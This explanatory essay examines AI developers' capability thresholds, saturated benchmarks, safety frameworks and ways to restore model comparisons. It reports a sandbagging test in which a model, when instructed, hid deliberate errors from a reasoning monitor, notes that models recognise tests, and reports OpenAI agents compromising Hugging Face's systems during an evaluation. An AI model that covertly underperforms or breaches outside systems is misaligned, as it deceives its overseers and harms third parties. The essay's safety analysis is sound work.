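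OpenAI tested Astra for the first ability in trials that its own experts supervised. The targets were a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened by their makers with extra defences. Astra had web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are other AI agents it could assign parts of the task. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Most vulnerability research with AI pairs the model with a specialist who does both, which makes it hard to say how much the model contributed.

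Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version they had given it lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and built a working exploit within 12 hours. A test limited to one working day would have recorded a failure on the browser.

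In Irregular's separate tests, Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases that used previously unknown flaws. In Irregular's ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded at least once in nine and Sol in six. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, which Irregular calls Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

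That last finding seems to contradict OpenAI's own trials. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts mistook a weaker build of the browser for a fully protected one. The conditions also differed, since Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. In any case, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a working exploit proves that the model can build one, while a failure may only mean that it needed more time or better tools.

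The decision still involved some judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" systems and OpenAI's expert trials covered two. Irregular's results add other kinds of system, though not fully hardened ones. Someone could reasonably ask for more targets before calling the condition met, but there is little doubt that Astra succeeded against the two in OpenAI's trials.

### What a saturated test could have contributed

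OpenAI's retired capture-the-flag set could not have provided any of this evidence. Sol had already solved 96.7% of its 63 challenges, so Astra could have solved at most two more than Sol, compared with 52 more on FrontierCyber. The seven Elite challenges begin to show where Astra's ability ends, but the retired set couldn't have, because it has no tasks that the best models reliably fail.

A harder capture-the-flag set would have separated the two models' scores again, but it would not have settled whether Astra was Critical. The programs in these challenges are deliberately vulnerable, and ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public. The Critical threshold concerns unreported flaws in systems whose makers have tried to remove them. To tell whether Astra had crossed it, OpenAI needed a different kind of task as well as a harder one.

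A saturated test could at most have prompted OpenAI to look further. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical, citing several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. A score near the maximum can support that statement because it shows no limit to the model's ability. But Sol's 96.7% showed no limit either, and OpenAI had rated Sol High. If a maximum score were the only warning, the developer would have to run long expert trials on every strong model.

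OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that by September 1 the company had gathered more evidence and now believed that the model met the threshold. The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" took 25 days, whereas a study in a biology laboratory can take months. Software suits this kind of demonstration because experts can give a model the real target on an isolated computer and see whether the exploit works, but nobody can responsibly do the same with a new pathogen.

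OpenAI also had a warning that did not come from a test result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists two developments from the previous weeks that had underscored the growing risks: the preliminary evidence about Astra, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been working on a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved, and it is the first model OpenAI has designated Critical, so the agents must have run on models with a lower rating or none. Such an incident is strong evidence of what models can do and is hard to dispute, but the warning comes only after someone has been harmed. It also depends on how the models behave as well as what they are able to do, so a more capable model that stayed within its instructions would have given no such warning.

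OpenAI has no further line to watch for in cybersecurity, because its framework has no level above Critical. Cybersecurity tests still register change, however. On OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, which uses 20 recent flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved in November. They are the best evidence of what current models cannot do, and are more informative than the seven from September. If the challenges are independent, a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time, but all 15 only about 0.2% of the time.

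### Biology, where OpenAI sees no crossing

GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold in biology. Where OpenAI tested both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version, the table gives the better result.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
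| How mutations change the function of a human protein, SHP2 | Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses of bacteria evolve alongside their hosts' DNA | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | Not given |

None of the tasks is itself a step towards a weapon. As with the tests for High, a low score counts as evidence that a model can't do something harder. OpenAI makes this argument explicitly about the SHP2 test, in which the model sees laboratory results for about half of 411 mutations and predicts the rest. This is a narrower problem than designing something new, so a model that does poorly at it may also be limited at design.

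On SHP2, Astra scored 0.10 higher than Sol, and two more gains of that size would bring a model to the threshold. The gap is much larger on the evolution test, where the score is based on the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the mutations that occurred. If OpenAI averages natural logarithms over those mutations, the helpful-only Astra gave them about one twenty-fourth of the probability the threshold requires.

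These tests have the headroom that the tests for High are losing, but their thresholds are provisional. OpenAI says the thresholds were difficult to set for all three new tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more. If OpenAI moved a threshold after a model had come close to it, a crossing would be hard to recognise, even if the reasons for the move were good.

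A threshold can also be impossible to reach. OpenAI's recent models have all scored about 0.53 on the virus-shell test. If errors in the laboratory data or missing information keep even a perfect model below the 0.600 threshold, the test could never reveal a crossing. OpenAI could check this by estimating how well a repeat of the experiment would predict the original results, because a model cannot be expected to predict them better than the repeat would.

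Room for scores to rise is useful only if a higher score would mean greater ability. One test that OpenAI retired asked models to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind. The threshold was a 90% win rate against a freely available design program, and Astra won 11.27% of the time, so scores had plenty of room to rise. But another AI model, rather than a laboratory, judged the designs. OpenAI expected that as models improved, it would become harder to tell whether they had learned more biology or had learned to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

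All four current tests measure the design of new biological material. With advice from outside scientists, OpenAI has identified four other obstacles an expert would face in creating a novel threat: coming up with the idea, doing the laboratory work, managing the operation, and automating the laboratory. A model could improve quickly at one of these without its score changing on any of the tests. This matters most for the part of the Critical definition that covers a model completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention, which none of the four automated tests measures. There is some evidence from human evaluation on the first obstacle, since thezvi reports that two leading experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak overall at thinking up threats.

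Average scores can also hide a first success. On SecureBio's test of evading DNA synthesis screening, the helpful-only version of Astra averaged 0.728, almost the same as Sol's 0.726. But Astra produced the first response SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both of the test's criteria. The reviewers doubted its efficiency and reliability, so it may not have been practical. A developer that looked only at the averages would have seen almost no difference between the models. When a threshold is defined by what a model *can* do, its best result may be more informative than its typical one.

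### The weakness of a low score

OpenAI's biology finding is based on a model's failures, so it could be falsely reassuring if the model deliberately held back. Its cybersecurity finding doesn't have this problem, because it is based on a model successfully producing a browser exploit.

To test whether it could detect deliberate underperformance, OpenAI instructed GPT-6.2 Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would do this unprompted. However, Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, which makes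 low scores harder to trust.

Comparing results from related tests offers a partial check. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argues that dangerous and harmless skills depend on much of the same knowledge, so a model that improves at ordinary biology but not at weapons-related biology should arouse suspicion. This check works only if neither test is saturated, because the score on a saturated test would stay flat even if the model had improved.

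Outside testers might notice what a developer misses, but they have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Its final report came on November 13, four days before the release. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That is enough time to run question sets and some agent tasks, but Astra's browser exploit took 41 hours in total, with experts watching. An outside tester on this schedule would probably miss a crossing that only shows up in long trials.

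### What would count as CB-2?

Anthropic's evidence about CB-2, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, relies more heavily on people. In February 2026, under its previous policy, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had largely saturated the company's automated biology tests for the next safety level, and that the tests no longer helped to rule that level out. In a trial it ran at the time, participants with access to the model performed about twice as well as those without it, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

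For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic drew on experts' ratings of the model's help and on the crop-defence exercise, in which the plant-disease specialists' plans did not stand out. The exercise is directly relevant to CB-2, which concerns whether a model can take the place of scarce specialists. But the specialists the model seemed to match were not the world-leading ones in CB-2's definition.

The exercise with Mythos 5.2 had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. According to results quoted by thezvi, 13 participants in the virus scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario believed that they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. The graders' figure of 15 eight-hour working days would mean that 120 hours of work was done in 16, but this is an estimate because no team did the work unaided.

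Other results suggest the opposite, including the feasibility scores, which have never risen above 3 out of 10. Anthropic describes the model's "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that is only superficially relevant or overestimating how new a minor variation is. It concludes that the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at recognising what is novel and which technical details matter.

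One of these two measures is already near its maximum. Of the 32 participants, 27 say the task would have been impossible without the model, so this count can rise by only five, and a much better model might score about the same. The feasibility score has most of its range left, so it is more likely to show if a future model crosses the line.

Zvi Mowshowitz's objection applies here, because Anthropic has not announced what feasibility score would count as crossing the threshold. If the next model's best report scored 5 out of 10, Anthropic could call this a crossing or another modest improvement, and nobody could show that it had broken its own rule. A series of modest improvements might then take a model past the threshold without any one of them leading to a new rating. Mowshowitz doubts that the current method would catch a sudden change in advance.

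There is a case for leaving the number open. CB-2 describes a role in a weapons project, and Anthropic can only test for it with stand-in tasks. Any number would apply to those tasks, and models might reach it long before they could do the real work, as they did at the lower thresholds. OpenAI set its numbers in advance but immediately had to call them preliminary.

A threshold constrains a company only if crossing it has a consequence. Anthropic had set one for Opus 4.6 on a task that involved speeding up code for AI chips. The threshold was a 300-fold speed-up, which Anthropic took to represent 40 hours of expert work. With experimental software around it, the model reached 427-fold. Anthropic reported the result and still concluded that the model was below the level in question. Mowshowitz's objection therefore holds in a modified form. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to let one score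 decide the rating, but it could still say beforehand which results would require it to explain why the rating had not changed.

### When a staff survey replaces the tests

That programming result was part of Anthropic's assessment of AI research ability. The threshold at the time was a model that could do the entire job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated evaluations, so they no longer helped to show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

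The question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better software and tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely" and reported that all of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 thought the model could already replace such a researcher or was likely to within three months.

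Anthropic had reason to follow up, because some of the five had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But contacting only the people who gave one answer can move the total in only one direction. If any of the other eleven had imagined too difficult a threshold, their answers went uncorrected. The five were also talking to their employer about an answer that could have delayed a product, and Mowshowitz suspects the follow-up reminded them of this.

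Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that the question asked what respondents thought more likely than not, whereas ruling out a danger requires confidence that it is absent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. Asking each person for a probability would have been easy and would have shown how close the group was to changing its mind.

The staff did have information that tests lack, since they used the model in their daily work. They reported that it struggled to manage week-long tasks on its own, revise plans when new information came in, and keep track of large codebases. But their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Estimates that vary this much would reveal a large jump in capability but not a moderate one. Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone" and thought it highly likely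 that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

OpenAI kept more of its tests usable in this area. It replaced saturated or faulty evaluations with a new suite, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra fell short of the High threshold in AI self-improvement. On one test, the model diagnosed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, below the indicative threshold. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High on the same suite. The researchers could detect the crossing because GPT-6 Astra's September scores had left room for improvement. The bug test won't help much with the next threshold, since GPT-6 Astra left only nine bugs undiagnosed.

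### An estimate on both sides of the line

By April, Anthropic had changed its threshold for AI research, which it now described as compressing two years of progress into one. This is easier to state than replacing a junior researcher, but the company must measure its rate of progress and work out how much of any increase is due to AI.

METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold increase, with a range of 1.3 to 3, is almost exactly at the doubling that Anthropic set as its threshold in April. METR also thought that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most, but not all, of the speed-up. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed in a twofold increase, its own contribution would be a factor of 1.8. Anthropic revised its threshold in August, so the comparison with a doubling may no longer be exact, but METR's range is too wide to show whether any threshold between 1.3 and 3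 has been crossed.

The assessment also covers a year in which Anthropic had reached more cautious conclusions. In April, Anthropic found that the gains of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, were above the previous trend. It attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR later judged that Anthropic's August risk report, too, had understated the acceleration. Anthropic may still have been right in April if AI's contribution grew mainly after that. But a rate of progress can only be measured across several months of models, so a doubling will have been under way for some time before anyone can detect it.

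In an amended securities filing dated November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies to a speed-up that is either observed or expected.

In the same week, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic in thezvi for deciding, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, that the model did not trigger what seems to be the same threshold. The card and the filing are compatible if the card describes what the model had already done and the filing describes where the company was heading. Even so, the company has declared the threshold met without identifying a model that crossed it. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements arrive late, and it lets the company start work on safeguards earlier.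 But outsiders can't check the internal expectations behind the forecast, and nobody can later match it to a particular test result.

### The jump that Anthropic's ratings did not show

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company noticing a large change that its formal ratings did not reflect. Anthropic saw early in training that the model was likely to be unusually capable. It held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, before letting staff use an early version widely on February 24. Testing then revealed what Anthropic called a "striking leap" in cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In April the company decided not to release it generally. It gave access to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

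Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, Anthropic considered the model's profile for known chemical and biological weapons effectively similar to that of earlier models. It judged the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty, and the risk of the model acting against its developer's wishes very low, though higher than before. Overall, it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it stated that the policy did not require it to withhold the model.

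The jump didn't show in the ratings because the policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, the main concern. It didn't show on Cybench either, because the test was saturated, with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both scoring 100%. ExploitBench still had room for higher scores in the spring, and Mythos Preview scored well above the publicly available models on it. So Anthropic was able to notice the change, and it acted on it. People who followed only its ratings, or only its Cybench scores, would have had no sign that this model was different from the one before.

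They might also have missed which company first reached OpenAI's highest level, Critical. To meet OpenAI's definition, a model must produce working exploits of unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in very similar terms in April, five months before OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating. Whether Mythos Preview would have qualified depends on how many systems it could break, how well protected they were and how serious the flaws were. No one has published a test of Mythos Preview against OpenAI's definition.

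## Does the loss matter if strong safeguards already apply?

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although none of the model's ratings required it to. If a company protects its models well whatever their rating, there is a good argument that losing finer measurements does little harm, because the company may have little need for them.

### The case that little is lost

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their ratings to trigger safeguards, not to rank models. A measurement helps with a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. Once a model has the safeguards for High, any result between High and Critical leaves them in place.

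OpenAI built similar reasoning into its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers a new release only if the model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm and the protections against each. OpenAI notes that it can reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need few new ones.

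Measurement also takes a lot of experts' time. Anthropic's exercise to test Mythos 5.2 against CB-2 took about 500 hours of participants' time, not counting grading. Repeating such an exercise just to find out how far a model is above CB-1 would keep the same experts from testing for the next threshold or trying to break the safeguards.

Applying safeguards by default also leaves a company with less to gain from a favourable test result. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes a problem with Anthropic's older policy. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it.

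The argument is strongest for smaller versions of a model. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same ratings as the flagship, Sol. If Luna is actually below the High threshold, the main harm is that users of a cheap model face some unnecessary restrictions.

### Safeguards that differ under one rating

Safeguards vary in strength, however, and how strong they need to be depends on the model. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 100. If a model gives working help with 2% of the requests that get through, then 0.02% of all dangerous requests succeed. If a more capable model, which could have the same rating, gives working help with 10%, the share rises to 0.1%. To bring it back to 0.02%, the developer needs a filter that misses only one request in 500.

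Anthropic restricted more biology requests for Mythos 5 and 5.1 than for earlier models with the same CB-1 rating. In its policy, it plans this kind of expansion for CB-2, applying protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses. Although the rating alone gave it no reason to, the company therefore moved towards the CB-2 protections while still judging that its models fell short of CB-2.

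The restrictions also depend on a comparison between two models. When Fable's classifiers block a biology request, they pass it to Opus 5. This makes the answer safer only if Opus 5 is less able to help with dangerous biology or has better protections. The Virology Capabilities Test gives little evidence that Opus 5 is less able, because chance could easily explain the small gap between the scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

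The exercise with Mythos 5.2 provides better evidence. The graders valued the teams' work at nearly twice as many working days as work done with Opus 5.5, which is newer than Opus 5. That result helps to justify using an older model as the fallback.

OpenAI also adjusts its safeguards within ratings. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, says that OpenAI tailors protections to a model's capability and how people will use it. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar check at each stage from training to release.

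Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's monitoring rules covers training and evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol, Terra and Luna have the same ratings in biology and cybersecurity, so OpenAI needs other evidence to decide which models the rule covers. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models, which is a reason not to apply the rule to every model.

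A developer could divide its ratings more finely. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in certain domains. But extra levels would separate models only if a test could show which level each model had reached.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A model can meet that description and still be rated CB-1, so the rating doesn't determine when a new analysis is required either.

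### Duties that depend on rival models

Both companies' policies contain clauses that change the company's duties depending on what competitors do. Anthropic's policy has three, and the first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those past its threshold for automated AI research.

| Clause | What the company must establish | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | It delays development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
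| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | It matches or exceeds their protections, and delays until it can |
| Anthropic, when a competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
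| OpenAI, when a competitor is careless | Rigorous confirmation that the competitor released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, under certain conditions |

The first two clauses may soon matter, now that Anthropic has declared that its threshold for AI research has been met. To apply the first clause, Anthropic would have to judge whether a competitor will soon have a highly capable model too.

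A High rating from OpenAI for AI self-improvement would not show whether a model had doubled the rate of AI progress, which is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next threshold, Critical, includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that only doubled OpenAI's rate of progress would fall well short of that speed-up, so it could have the same High rating as a model with a much smaller effect.

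The first clause doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything unless it has clear evidence about its competitors. The second has the same weakness, since it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement, and says it might pause in other circumstances too.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from strong protections and let the company lower them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The new policy starts from weaker protections and adds more if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Without evidence about competitors, the stronger protections would have stayed in place under the old policy, but the weaker ones stay in place under the new one. The practical difference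 may be smaller, because Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old policy anyway.

OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old one. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

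When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released "a similar model", but the clause only requires the rival's model to be rated High or Critical. If a competitor released a poorly protected model just above the High threshold, OpenAI might want to relax the safeguards on a much more capable model with the same rating. OpenAI would need to know how much more capable its model was to show that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the risk.

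OpenAI has not confirmed that its own models are High in biology, so it is also unclear how it could rigorously confirm this for a competitor's model. OpenAI decides which standard to use. If it insists on a demonstration, the clause will rarely apply in biology, but if it accepts a score above its 31% threshold on the virology test, almost any frontier model would count.

A company can also argue that its new model adds little to a danger that other models already pose. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. A saturated test could make the argument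 look stronger than it is, because a new model with the maximum score seems no more dangerous than an older one with the same score, even if it is far more capable.

### Can equal scores excuse a model from testing in Europe?

In Europe, equal scores can help excuse a company from some of its duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's rules for the most advanced models, as the European Commission published them in July 2025. These rules allow lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model.

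The reference model must have completed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. The company must also know the model in detail, which in practice rules out most competitors' models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk explaining the rules, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once and first shows that the largest is safe.

A new model must meet three conditions, which the company assesses separately for each kind of risk. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". These benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the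 company must have no reason, including any known difference between the models, to expect materially greater risk. It must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement errors.

Read on its own, the second condition is one a company could meet with a saturated benchmark, because the chapter does not mention saturation. Two perfect scores fit the wording especially well because they are equal and the usual formula gives each a margin of error of zero, but such a tie is almost no evidence that the models are equally capable. A company would find it harder to call the margin of error negligible on the virology test, where chance alone can produce a gap of about five points.

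The rest of the chapter makes this reading hard to defend. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, and a test that no longer separates recent models hardly qualifies. The new model also must not score higher on any relevant benchmark, so a higher score on a single harder test would be enough to fail this condition.

Much therefore depends on which tests a company uses. If it compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra only on virus shells and human pathogens, where they nearly tie, it might conclude that Astra was no more capable. If it also tested how well they rebuild published biological AI models, where Astra did much better, it would have to explain why the increase did not matter.

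Equal scores on a saturated benchmark therefore can't justify the exemption by themselves. The main weakness is that the third condition covers only differences the company knows about or has reason to suspect. If its models get the maximum score on all its biological tests, the company might honestly be unaware of a large difference.

The exemption also removes some of the checks most likely to reveal one. The company no longer has to get independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or to give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the report updates otherwise required every six months. It still has to justify the exemption to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, and the office could object.

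The chapter does seem to guard against gradual drift. Without the requirement for a full assessment, a company could compare each model only with the one before and treat every small improvement as negligible, even if the tenth model was far more capable than the first. Comparing each model with the first would show the total increase. But if the benchmark is saturated, the tenth model might still tie with the first, and the comparison would not show the increase.

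Elsewhere, the Code requires measurements that would be unnecessary if the "little is lost" argument were right. Companies must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, but they need some idea of how fast capabilities are growing, even if their current safeguards are adequate.

Companies must also define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The governance framework OpenAI published in May 2026 has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the third is defined almost identically to Critical, which GPT-6 Astra has already reached. Unless OpenAI has since added a fourth tier, it has no unreached tier left.

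### Would a ranking do harm?

Better comparisons could be dangerous. Someone planning an attack might use a published ranking to choose which model to try first. A ranking could also encourage companies to compete on dangerous capabilities. The ability to find software flaws appeals to customers who defend computer systems, so a company might train its models to rank higher.

The first danger is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. When a model is available only through the developer's service, an attacker also has to get past the safeguards, so a capability ranking is a poor guide. Developers and SecureBio already publish test scores for named models, so much of the information is public. A more accurate ranking would still help an attacker more than scattered scores that are hard to compare.

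Developers could avoid much of this risk by giving the results to regulators privately. Under the EU Code, companies must give the AI Office their model reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The reports must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how the company ran and scored each test, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Companies may remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish.

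Private reporting doesn't make the results comparable, however. If OpenAI and Anthropic send the AI Office scores from differently designed virus-shell tests, its staff will have the same difficulty comparing them as outside readers. They would at least have enough detail to see how the tests differ and could ask the companies about it.

The AI Office also needs people to do this work. When the chapter appeared, the experts who had led its drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI and consider how these affected the office's work.

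Private reporting also would not give companies the evidence they need to apply their competitor clauses. Anthropic cannot use a confidential report about an OpenAI model to decide whether either company has a clear lead. A regulator could tell both companies which of them was ahead without publishing the scores, but that might encourage the race that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

### When missing evidence leads to less protection

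Whether the loss does harm depends largely on what happens when a comparison is impossible. Under a default designation, the developer applies the stronger safeguards anyway, so the loss is mostly harmless for deciding whether a model needs them. The EU Code has a similar rule for security. It exempts a company from protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. A tie on a saturated test does not show that the model is less capable, so the protections stay.

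Biologists lose useful help when a developer keeps strict restrictions on a weaker model because it can't show that lighter ones would be safe. This hurts medicine, but the developer can loosen the restrictions once it has better evidence.

The loss is more serious when missing evidence weakens a duty, as it can under Anthropic's first two competitor clauses and the EU's exemption for similarly safe models. It also matters when a decision has no cautious default. For example, a developer has to choose how strict to make its filters and which older model should answer blocked requests. A regulator with time to examine only one company's model closely has to choose which one, and a rating that the models share doesn't help it choose.

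## How can comparisons be restored?

The easiest remedy is to re-examine tests the models have already passed. A score records only whether a model solved each task. The transcript, a full record of the model's reasoning, messages and tool use, also shows how the model solved it.

### Reading more from a saturated test

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested how well transcripts of correct solutions predict a model's ability on harder tasks. The researchers could not have checked their predictions on tests that are saturated today, so they recreated the problem with past releases. They grouped models into six-month release periods and used the models from one period as references to predict the abilities of the next period's models. The main results cover 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

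The researchers then split the tasks in each domain into saturated tasks, which the three strongest reference models all solved, and unsaturated tasks, which at least one of them failed. The prediction methods used only transcripts of saturated tasks that the model had solved, so they could not identify a weaker model by its wrong answers. The researchers measured each model's actual ability by applying item response theory to the unsaturated tasks.

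The most successful method was pairwise judging. An AI judge read two correct solutions to the same task and had to say which came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever solution came first. The judge also compared reference models of known ability with each other, which showed how large a difference in ability a given margin in its verdicts represented.

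The table gives the mean squared error of each method's predictions. The baseline uses only the saturated scores, so it assigns every new model the average ability of the reference models.

| Domain | Pairwise judging | Judge scores one transcript at a time | Numerical summaries of the text | Simple features, such as length | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 0.70 | 2.14 |
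| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Science | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| All four | 0.26 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.37 |

Pairwise judging reduced the error by a factor of 5.3 overall, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. Someone who expected progress to continue would probably beat it too.

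The error of 0.26 is squared, so a typical prediction was off by about half a unit of ability. In cybersecurity, the average model of early 2026 was about 0.9 units better than the average model of late 2025, and the eight newer models were all within about one unit of each other. Pairwise judging is therefore accurate enough to detect progress from one generation to the next, but often too imprecise to rank two models released around the same time.

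The researchers defined saturation fairly leniently, since weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" tasks. When they kept only tasks that every model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. The error was still well below the baseline's in coding (19%) and cybersecurity (40%), but slightly above it in science (118%). The researchers point out that science tasks often produce short transcripts, which give a judge less to compare. That is discouraging for dangerous capability evaluations in biology, many of which are question sets.

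### When the judge misreads a new kind of model

Pairwise judging failed badly on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, judges from late 2024 underestimated five such models from early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period.

Hiding the long reasoning from the judges only roughly halved the error, so confusion over it cannot fully explain the failure. A large jump in ability does not seem to be enough to cause the failure either, because in the main tests the error did not grow as target models moved further ahead of the best reference model. The new models' solutions probably no longer related to their ability in the way the judges had learned from older models. Pairwise judging can therefore track growth while models change gradually,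 but it is poorly suited to detecting when a model crosses a new threshold. A developer that relied on it in early 2025 would have missed most of an unusually large advance.

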